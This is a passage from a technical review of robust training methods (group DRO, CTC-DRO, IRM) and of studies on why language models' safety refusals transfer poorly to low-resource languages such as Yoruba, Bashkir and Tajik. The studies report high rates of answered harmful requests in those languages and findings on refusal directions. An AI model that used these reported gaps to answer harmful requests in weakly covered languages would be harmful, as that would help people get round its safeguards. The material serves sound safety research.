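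A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. In a comparison with more careful tuning, this came close to group DRO on the images (88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds) but did much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%). Models also generalize less well on small groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 1, this would add 0.10 to the loss for the group of 100 Swahili examples above and 0.01 to the loss for the group of 9,900 English ones. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

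### Translation and creole languages

Plain group DRO did poorly when researchers first treated each language as a group. In *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021) trained models to translate between English and German, French, Tamil and Turkish, using about five million sentence pairs, of which half were German and 4% Turkish. The table shows average BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

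| Method | Into English | From English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM with tuned sampling | 24.76 | 20.29 |
| Group DRO | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| Chi-square variant | 25.06 | 20.72 |

Group DRO did not reliably help even Tamil, which had the lowest scores. Tamil's score fell from 16.31 to 15.78 for translation into English and rose from 10.04 to 10.29 for translation from English.

Zhou and colleagues criticise group DRO because its objective counts only the largest loss. If one model has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 in three languages and another has 1.0 in all of them, group DRO ranks the second higher, though few developers would choose it. Their variant keeps the languages' weights within a set chi-square distance of their shares of the data. With equal shares in this example, the worst language can have at most about 54% of the weight, so the weighted losses are 0.64 and 1.0 and the first model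 ranks higher. The variant also resamples the data once per pass instead of scaling individual gradients, because the scaling had harmed training.

In *On Language Models for Creoles*, Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) tested whether grouping the data by language is useful. They continued training BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, on Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Haitian Creole, along with languages that had influenced each. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, using languages as groups, random groups, or a single group containing all the data. For Nigerian Pidgin, the model's first guess at a missing word was right 63.8% of the time after ordinary training, 60.4% with language groups, 60.4% with random groups and 61.0% with one group.

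Language groups did no better than random ones, which counts against the worst-group view. But the single-group result makes the experiment hard to interpret. With one group, the worst loss is the average loss, so the objective is the same as in ordinary training, but accuracy was almost three points lower overall and eleven points lower for Haitian Creole. Some other difference between the training runs probably explains much of the gap. Smaller models and stronger regularization did not close it.

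### Losses that cannot be compared

Group DRO treats a higher loss as a sign of worse performance, which is often wrong when comparing languages. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the algorithm kept raising the weight of Korean, which had more data than any other language in its set. Korean differs greatly from English, so its translations are inherently less predictable. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting an ordinary model's loss in each language from that language's training loss.

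Gao, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Language-Independent Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the extreme case, in which the best possible model for one language still has a higher loss on that language than on any other. That model is the group DRO solution, so the developer could discard the data from all the other languages and still reach it.

*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in speech recognition. Its models use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is computed from the total probability of all the ways to align a transcript with the audio. The probability of each alignment is a product with one factor per time step, so longer recordings usually have a higher loss even when the transcript is just as accurate. The Spanish data contained many long recordings, and group DRO gave Spanish a large weight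 even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best.

Their method, CTC-DRO, makes two corrections. It fills each batch with recordings from one language up to a fixed total duration, about 50 seconds, and adds up their losses, so that every language's figure covers the same amount of audio. It also divides each loss in the weight update by the language's current weight plus a constant α:

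qₑ ← qₑ · exp( η Lₑ / (qₑ + α) ), then divide by the sum.

Here Lₑ is the summed loss for language e. A language with a large weight now gains less weight from the same loss. With constant losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 and α = 0.1, the weights settle at about 0.06, 0.23 and 0.71, whereas ordinary group DRO would move all the weight to the language with the highest loss.

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two speech models on sets of six languages, in 14 settings. Group DRO raised the error on the worst language in 7 settings and the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst-language error in all 14 settings and the average error in 13. In one setting, the character error rate for Cantonese was 66.9% after ordinary training, 105.4% with group DRO and 48.1% with CTC-DRO. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.) In another setting, removing either of CTC-DRO's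 corrections raised the worst-language error, from 57.5% with the full method to 84.6% without the matched durations and 102.1% without the change to the weight update.

This is the best evidence that worst-group training can help languages, but every test language was also a training language. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a related method improved results in five languages, most of all in Portuguese, which had the least transcribed speech. Its groups are codebooks, the sets of labels the model learns to predict from raw audio, so it does not test language groups either.

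### Results on languages left out of training

Gao and colleagues trained a speech recognizer on 15 languages and tested it on five unseen ones, each from the same family as one of the training languages. On the unseen languages, the error rate in transcribing sounds was 60.7% with ordinary training, 61.4% with DRO and 62.0% with IRM. On the training languages, it was 30.6% with ordinary training and 36.1% with DRO. When they trained only on Czech, Bulgarian and Polish, the error rate on Croatian, French and German was 64.4% with ordinary training and 67.8% with DRO.

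They also used the CTC loss, so poor comparability could explain these results. But another experiment on the same six languages did not need CTC, because the model classified single sounds that the researchers had already cut out of the recordings. DRO was still slightly worse on the unseen languages, with an error of 55.5% against 54.7%.

The results for text are a little better. In *Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing with Worst-Case Aware Automated Curriculum Learning*, de Lhoneux, Zhang and Søgaard (2022) trained models to analyse sentence structure in 13 languages and tested them on 30 others. With the multilingual model mBERT, their method analysed 36.4% of words correctly, compared with 35.2% for the best ordinary sampling scheme. With the stronger XLM-R, the figures were 42.3% and 41.9%. The method can be set to always train on the worst language, to draw languages in proportion to their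 losses, or to mix the two. The best mBERT score came from drawing in proportion to loss, while always choosing the worst language scored 36.1%. The small gain therefore seems to come from training more on hard languages, and always choosing the worst one adds nothing further.

Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, explain why protecting the worst-served language in training might help. The usual theory treats training and test languages as random draws from the same population, but the main collection of grammatically annotated text covered only 18 of the world's 245 language families. It is reasonable to hope, though not proven, that a model that also does well in the least typical training languages will cope better with the many languages unlike any it was trained on. On languages from under-represented families,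 their methods brought modest average gains and mixed results for the worst language.

### What this means for refusal

Refusal losses have the same comparability problem. For a harmful prompt, the SFT loss splits into two parts:

−log P(refuse) − log P(this wording, given a refusal).

The loss depends on both whether the model refuses and how it words the refusal, but only whether it refuses concerns safety. Suppose the model refuses 99% of the time in both English and Swahili, but chooses between 2 equally likely wordings in English and 50 in Swahili. The loss is 0.70 in English and 3.92 in Swahili. If the English refusal rate falls to 50%, the English loss rises only to 1.39, and group DRO still puts its weight on Swahili. Averaging the loss over tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes) corrects for differences in length, but not for differences in how predictable the wording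 is.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, which cancels part of this effect but also gives every language the same starting loss. The two models are identical at the start of DPO, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair, whether the model already refuses reliably in that language or answers everything. Group DRO then adds weight to the languages where the loss falls most slowly, which need not be the ones where the model is least safe.

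The more direct solution is to set each language's weight by its attack success rate and over-refusal on a small development set, while still updating the model with the usual loss. Bartelds and colleagues considered a similar approach for speech but judged that it would take too much computation, because the model has to produce full outputs during training. For refusal training, it would also need a judge that is equally accurate in every language.

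A further change, based on one of Ponti and colleagues' methods, would be to keep the loss in each language below a cap instead of minimizing the largest loss. For refusal, a language would stop gaining weight once its ASR fell below, say, 1%. A language that could never reach the cap would gain weight indefinitely.

Researchers have already combined worst-group training with preference optimization. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the largest DPO loss over groups of people with different opinions, and report better results for the worst-served groups. *TPO* (2026) builds a hierarchical version of group DRO for DPO. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect against changes in the prompts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*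 (2026) compares its method with several forms of preference tuning, including a "robust" DPO, but that version guards against wrong preference labels. No published study appears to have used group DRO with languages as the groups in refusal training or other multilingual safety tuning.

Giving a language extra weight also helps only if its examples can teach the model something. *The Achilles Heel of Large Language Models* (2024) describes training on translated preference data with both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training in high-resource languages made the model less harmful, but low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. Neuwinger and colleagues' low rates for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese suggest that newer models and data have eased this problem, at least for languages with some presence in pretraining.

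## The view that invariance penalties do not deliver what they promise

Critics of invariance penalties agree that models learn spurious features but dispute that the penalties remove them. They expect well-tuned ERM to do about as well with less trouble. Their evidence comes from proofs about simple statistical models and from experiments, nearly all of them in classification.

### More spurious features than languages

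Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model where every input mixes two kinds of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while environmental features relate to it differently in each environment. For a label y of +1 or −1, the features follow normal distributions with means

y·μ for the invariant features and y·μₑ for the environmental ones,

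where μ is fixed and μₑ depends on the environment e. Let m be the number of training environments and k the number of environmental features. If the mixing is linear and the environments differ enough, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features exactly when m > k. If m ≤ k, some predictor that uses environmental features passes the IRM test and has a lower training loss than the right predictor, so IRM prefers it.

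Each training language adds one equation that a combination of cues must satisfy to look invariant. With too few languages, some combination satisfies them all. In the section on IRM, the example had only one surface cue, and two training languages were enough. The following invented figures add a second cue. They show the average value of each feature for harmful requests. The averages for harmless requests have the opposite sign, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1.

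| | English | Hindi | Swahili (unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Cue A | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cue B | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Either cue alone would fail the IRM test because it is stronger in one training language than in the other, but their sum passes because it is equally strong in both. A model that uses only content is right on 85% of requests in English, Hindi and Swahili. IRM instead selects a model that uses both content and the sum, and this model is right on 96% of requests in English and Hindi but only 30% in Swahili. Adding a third training language in which cue A averages 1 and cue B averages 0 would solve the problem, because no combination of the two cues would then be equally strong in all three training languages.

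A developer with twelve training languages therefore has the guarantee only if at most eleven features vary. Because k counts varying features rather than the width of the network, a wide network with few varying cues needs far fewer languages than Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires. For real refusal data, k is unknown, so twelve languages could be enough or far too few. Stock phrases, politeness, length, topic, word order and traces of machine translation could all vary, and each might take up several dimensions. Translations of one English dataset may also add few useful equations.

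### A predictor that looks invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features when the environmental features have values typical of some training environment. Otherwise it uses all the features, as ERM would.

The IRM penalty can hardly detect this predictor, because almost no training data falls in the outer region. The share that does is at most

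exp( −k · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 ),

where ε sets the size of the inner region. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, it is about four in a million, so a typical refusal dataset would probably not contain a single such request. In a new environment far from all the training ones, however, nearly every input falls in the outer region. If the cues also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Similar results hold for V-REx and several other penalties.

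The theorem's requirement that the new language be "far" from the training languages is demanding. With twelve training languages, 100 varying features and ε = 2, the 97% figure requires the new language to differ from each training language by about 4.4 standard deviations per feature. Many unseen languages may be closer than that. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists and nearly minimizes the objective, not that ordinary training would find it. Still, it undermines the inference that a model that looks invariant in ten languages has learned a rule that holds in the eleventh. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that when the training environments cover the range of new ones, ERM should also do well, which leaves IRM little room to improve on it.

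### What the practical penalty checks

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a model's predictions would lower the loss, which is a weaker test than full invariance requires. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that using this weaker test can produce a worse predictor than ERM does.

Its example is a simplified version of the coloured digits. The digit's shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Its colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error, and the data are unlimited.

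| Method | Loss in training | Loss in the test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM uses shape alone, but IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. When shape and colour disagree, both still lean towards the shape, but ERM's prediction is 0.45 and IRMv1's is only 0.29. Scaling IRMv1's predictor up or down would not reduce its loss in either training environment, so it passes the weaker test, and it has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor. Adding more environments of the same kind, even an unlimited number, would not change the result as long as colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

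This failure affects confidence more than decisions. All three trained predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers, because each follows shape when the two features disagree. If refusal depended only on the sign of a score, the failure would do no harm. But a language model usually samples its response, so a less confident refusal means it will sometimes comply. When the researchers trained real networks on coloured digits in this setting, IRMv1 performed about as well as ERM.

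Even full IRM can select the worse of two invariant predictors. In another example from the same paper, each of two features has a constant relationship with the label whenever it is informative, but one of them is informative more often in some environments than in others. IRM selects that feature if it is often informative in the training environments, and then predicts less well where it is rarely informative. For refusal, such a feature might be the explicit name of a weapon, which could indicate harm equally well in every language but appear less often where people use slang or euphemism.

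Sampling noise can also make the method fail. With three training environments, the exact versions of the method found the right predictor. But when the researchers shifted the rates of agreement by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might, the version that checks only scaling rejected every predictor except the one that always outputs zero. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates such noise, so a developer has to choose λ carefully.

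### DomainBed

The choice of settings such as λ explains much of the disagreement between early experiments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets using a common test suite, DomainBed (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose the best in three ways. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows percent accuracy in the held-out domains.

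| Data used to choose settings | ERM, average | IRM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures. IRM beat ERM only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test domain, which a developer would not have. That lead came entirely from the coloured digits, the dataset designed to illustrate IRM. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 1.8 points lower than ERM.

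Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM baseline was strong because they used a larger network, varied the training images and tuned carefully. They said that their results did not refute earlier work and that other methods might also gain from the same techniques. They concluded that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

That conclusion is a problem for IRM in refusal training. In the earlier illustration with one cue, a cue-based model would score better on spare English and Hindi data. Holding out Hindi would not help, because a cue-based model trained on English alone has a loss of 0.37 in Hindi, lower than the 0.51 for a content-based model. The developer would choose a large λ only by testing on a language where the cue fails, such as Swahili. But a developer who has labelled Swahili requests for this purpose could train on them instead.

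### Tests on text

DomainBed contains only images, and in most of its datasets the domain changes how an object looks but not how the image relates to its label. Text classification is a closer comparison with refusal. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They began with an artificial task and made it more realistic in stages. In each case, a cue was more reliable in one training environment than in the other and misleading in the test set. The table shows test accuracy (F1 in the last row), in percent.

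| Task and cue | ERM | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial task, added letter | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences, inserted marker | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Real sentences, wording of the second sentence | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Real sentences, words shared by both sentences | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM's advantage shrinks from 100 points to between one and three. In the experiment with inserted markers, a model trained without any markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. IRM was also less accurate than ERM where the cue was absent, scoring 82.6% against 84.5% in the experiment on the second sentence's wording. It did no better than ERM on one outside test set designed to expose such cues, and worse on another.

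Dranker and colleagues give a plausible reason for the small gains. The real sentences predicted the label better than the inserted markers did (about 90% against 80%), so ERM already relied mostly on the sentences. In the artificial task, the researchers had made the labels noisy enough that the cue was the better predictor. For refusal, a capable model can probably recognize most harmful requests from their content, so ERM may rely little on cues, which would leave little for IRM to correct.

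They also found that IRM tended to outperform ERM when the cue was common, the cue strongly predicted the label, and the training set was large. When any of these conditions was missing, IRM was less stable and ERM did better. Some IRM runs on natural cues performed near chance even on the training data. The main experiments with natural cues used roughly 245,000 to 305,000 training examples, and ERM usually did better with smaller sets. A developer with 10,000 refusals and harmless answers in a dozen languages would have far less data, although fine-tuning a modern model may require less than fine-tuning BERT did.

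Toxicity classification is closer in subject to refusal. Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on news articles. They selected the data so that whether a comment mentioned a particular group matched whether it was toxic 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. They estimated that a classifier that ignored these mentions could reach about 80% accuracy.

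| Group mentioned | ERM | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslims | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| People with mental illness or disabilities | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM helped for three of the four groups, but its settings were chosen partly on the test data, which gave it an advantage. To find out what IRM had learned, the researchers replaced the text representation with one that summed the vectors of all the words, which gave longer comments larger values, and with another that averaged them, which hid length. IRM scored 62.3% with the sum and 50.0%, or chance, with the average. It had most likely learned to rely on comment length, which predicted toxicity equally well in both training environments.

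Length does not make a comment toxic, and a classifier that relies on it could easily fail on another website. Refusal data could have the same flaw if harmful requests tend to be longer than harmless ones in every training language. Length would then pass the IRM test, and the model might comply with short harmful requests. Adding languages would reveal the problem only if length and harmfulness were not linked in the same way in their data.

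### Benchmarks and reviews since 2025

DomainBed's results still dominate the discussion. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists averages of 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO over five image datasets. For one of these datasets, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives the same figures as the 2025 work: 85.5%, 83.5% and 84.4% for the three methods, respectively. Both tables appear to reprint a later set of DomainBed results, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

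In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) review the evidence that ERM on pooled data is hard to beat. They cite Teterwak and others (2025), who found that better tuning alone put ERM ahead of all recent methods on DomainBed. They attribute ERM's strength to the fact that, in the usual image benchmarks, a single classifier can be correct in every domain. A dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so a model trained on both can classify it without identifying the type of image.

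They make this precise by comparing the best classifier that sees only the input with the best one that also has information about the domain. The difference between their error rates is at most the probability that they disagree, so if they disagree on 3% of inputs, information about the domain can lower the error rate by at most 3 percentage points. When they disagree often, a single classifier is inadequate, and a penalty that forces all domains to share one does not help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, likewise call invariance too restrictive when the correct rule varies. Their method trains a classifier for each source domain and weights each one by how closely unlabelled data from the new domain resemble its source.

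These arguments leave IRM useful only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where one rule holds in every environment but the training data contain cues strong enough to lead ERM away from it. Refusal may sometimes be such a case, particularly where labels are noisy or a model understands a language poorly. IRM did not help in Gao and colleagues' speech experiments, where the environments were languages.

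### Replies in defence of IRM

Some of IRM's defenders reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that averages over test domains hide what specialised methods achieve, and recommends also reporting a model's performance in its worst domains. That recommendation is reasonable for refusal, but a developer would still need evidence that IRM in particular improves refusal in the worst-performing languages.

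Another reply, from Ahuja and colleagues, combines the invariance test with an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that retains the least information about the input. If content alone determines the label, a surface cue adds information without improving predictions, so the bottleneck removes it. If the labels are noisy, the cue does improve predictions in training, as in the table with cues A and B, so the developer has to decide how much training accuracy to give up to remove it.

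The most direct reply is that IRM needs environments in which spurious features vary, and many benchmarks lack them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. The researchers tested three ways a text shortcut can arise: the label produces it, a hidden common cause produces both, or the selection of examples links the two. They created each kind of shortcut in three datasets, of book reviews, news articles and film plots. In most cases the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and it always pointed to the wrong label in the test set.

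IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with a shortcut produced by the label, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data resembling the training set, IRM was less accurate than ERM by between 2.2 and 11.7 points. Small differences between the environments were often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, but with no difference it behaved like ERM.

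Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM, and IRM was more accurate for every pair.

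The result was weaker when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. The researchers inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly in positive reviews and the other mostly in negative ones. With λ = 10, IRM raised overall test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, overall accuracy fell to 70.4%, although accuracy on reviews with the misleading actor rose from 57.4% to 67.1%. Many cues in refusal data are more like the actors' names than like random markers. The word "bomb", for instance, appears in harmless history questions but is also some evidence of harm.

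IRM did much better here than in the work of Dranker and colleagues, which may be partly because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model, DistilBERT, frozen and trained only a linear layer on top. This setup is close to the linear setting of Rosenfeld and colleagues, where two environments are enough to expose a single varying feature. Grunenwald and colleagues also added label noise in several experiments, which made content less useful than the shortcut. Both choices suit the study's purpose of isolating the effect of the objective, but they also favour IRM.

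In both studies the researchers knew the shortcut when they built the environments. Dranker and colleagues handled natural cues by training a separate model on the cue alone, sorting examples by whether that model was right, and mixing the two groups in different proportions. A developer could do the same with refusal data. But someone who can identify the cue this well can also balance the data, which makes the penalty unnecessary. IRM is most valuable when natural differences between languages expose cues that nobody has identified, and these experiments provide little evidence about that case.

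### Which objections apply to refusal

The counting argument applies most directly if the developer freezes the model and trains a linear classifier on its internal state to decide whether to refuse. This setup resembles the one where IRM has worked best, so it is also the most promising place to try IRM. Refusal training normally changes the whole network, which makes the result on nonlinear predictors relevant. It is not known whether real training ends up near the predictor in that proof.

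Multiplying a language model's token scores by a constant is the same as changing its temperature, the setting that controls how random its sampling is. Applied to the SFT loss, IRMv1's scaling test would therefore check whether one temperature suits every training language. This is a weak test of refusal, because most tokens concern the wording of a response, and errors in wording can cancel out errors in the decision to refuse. A penalty on a single score for refusing or complying would avoid this problem.

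With DPO, the same scaling amounts to a change in β. If s is the whole quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, the derivative for one pair is

−s · σ(−s).

It is zero at the start of training, when s = 0 for every pair, and almost zero again once the model strongly prefers the right response. At s = 5 it is only −0.03, and the penalty is the square of the average. A large model that fits the preference pairs well in every training language will therefore receive almost no penalty, whatever features it uses. As with group DRO, early stopping or stronger regularization might help.

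The difficulty of choosing λ carries over fully, because it comes from the lack of data in the unseen language, not from the type of model. The instability Dranker and colleagues observed may or may not carry over. A collapsed model would probably refuse everything or nothing, and a developer would notice this immediately from the ASR and over-refusal in the training languages.

The size of any benefit is much harder to predict. It depends on whether refusal data contain cues that are common, strong and uneven across languages, and on how much a modern model relies on these cues when it can already interpret the request. The text experiments here used logistic regression, BERT or DistilBERT to choose between a few labels, so they are weak evidence about a model that was pretrained on a hundred languages and generates its own refusals.

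## The view that transfer comes from representations learned in pretraining

IRM and group DRO can guarantee refusal in an unseen language only if the model represents requests in that language much as it represents requests in the training languages. On the pretraining view, this similarity is nearly enough for refusal to transfer. Pretraining already gives an Italian request and its English original similar internal features, so ordinary refusal training in English also works in Italian without an invariance penalty. Where the features differ, refusal fails, and changing the training objective will not help much.

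To put this formally, write the refusal score, which is above zero when the model refuses, as

M(x) = w·Φ(x) − τ

where Φ(x) is the model's representation of request x, w is a vector of weights and τ is a threshold. For a translation x′ of the same request,

|M(x′) − M(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖.

If the right-hand side is smaller than the English score, the model refuses the translation too. Fine-tuning also changes Φ, but if the model uses the same features for both languages, a change made for English also affects the other language.

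Evidence that multilingual models share features across languages predates the work on refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reviews earlier studies in which models developed such features without explicit training for them, and in which models trained mostly on English often used English as an intermediate step. If English has this special role, refusal should transfer from English to other languages, but if the features aren't tied to a particular language, it should transfer just as well from German or Thai.

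### The refusal direction in 14 languages

To test this, the researchers translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate and called the resulting dataset PolyRefuse. For each language they computed a refusal direction,

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts),

at one layer of the model and one position near the end of the prompt.

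The directions were roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to a model's activations made it refuse more in nearly every language, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. These interventions show that the direction causally influences refusal.

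Harmful and harmless prompts separated more clearly in some languages than in others. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests answered (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 82.9 |
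| Llama-3.1-8B, separation | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmful requests answered (%) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, separation | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The researchers conclude that weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English is a key reason refusal fails in other languages. The Gemma figures fit this, but the Llama figures do not. By silhouette score, Llama separates the Yoruba prompts better than the German ones, yet it answers 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that lie close together without being far from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse.

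The parallel directions are also weaker evidence for the pretraining view than they seem. Before computing each direction, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, which may have made the languages look more alike. The models' developers had also already tuned them for safety, possibly in several of the 14 languages. Multilingual safety tuning could have produced the shared direction, in which case pretraining would explain less of the similarity.

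Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut these rates to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any of the languages, including the one they were computed from.

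The similarity also depended on the layer. At layer 30, which worked best for English, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The similarity peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A study of a single layer can therefore miss a direction that two languages share. Ivanova tested only one model, so these depths may be specific to it.

### Harmfulness without refusal

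A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The low-resource languages, each with a share below 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

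| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

They then computed one direction v from the ten high-resource languages and gave every prompt the score

s(x) = h(x)·v,

where h(x) is the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. To see how well this score separates harmful from harmless prompts, they used the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst low-resource case. Several combinations of model and language had both a high AUC and a low refusal rate.

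*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of 18 languages in four resource tiers, found much the same pattern down to the third tier, where a classifier reading the model's activations still detected harmfulness in prompts the model failed to refuse. In the lowest tier, however, a few failures occurred because the model no longer detected the harm. The separation between harmful and harmless prompts emerged by the middle layers, and later layers did not strengthen it where it was weak.

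The high AUC may overstate how well models detect harm. PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from safety test sets and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm, and much of that difference survives translation, so the AUC in Amharic could partly reflect differences in topic. Adding the direction increases refusal, so it can't only mark where a prompt came from. Still, a stricter test would use harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, like those Neuwinger and colleagues wrote.

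A model can also detect that a request is harmful without understanding it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Harmful responses were less common in those languages than in English (52.7% versus 64.3%), mostly because more attempts to answer failed (22.0% versus 8.2%). Refusals stayed near 25%. Models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and closed commercial models did much better, and refusal was their most common response in every language.

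Aziz and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the gap they found may be larger than in current leading models. But Faruna (2026) also found a large gap in a commercial model. In *LSR*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 35% to 55% in several West African languages. The test had only 14 prompts, so each one moves the rate by about 7 percentage points.

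### One representation, different thresholds

Aziz and colleagues also found that scores were lower in low-resource languages, especially for harmful prompts. A model can then rank prompts well but refuse too few of the harmful ones. In an invented example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the Swahili scores are all 1.5 lower than the English ones.

| | English, threshold 2.5 | Swahili, threshold 2.5 | Swahili, threshold 1.0 |
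| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, harmful | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average score, harmless | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 93% | 50% | 93% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 7% | 0.1% | 7% |

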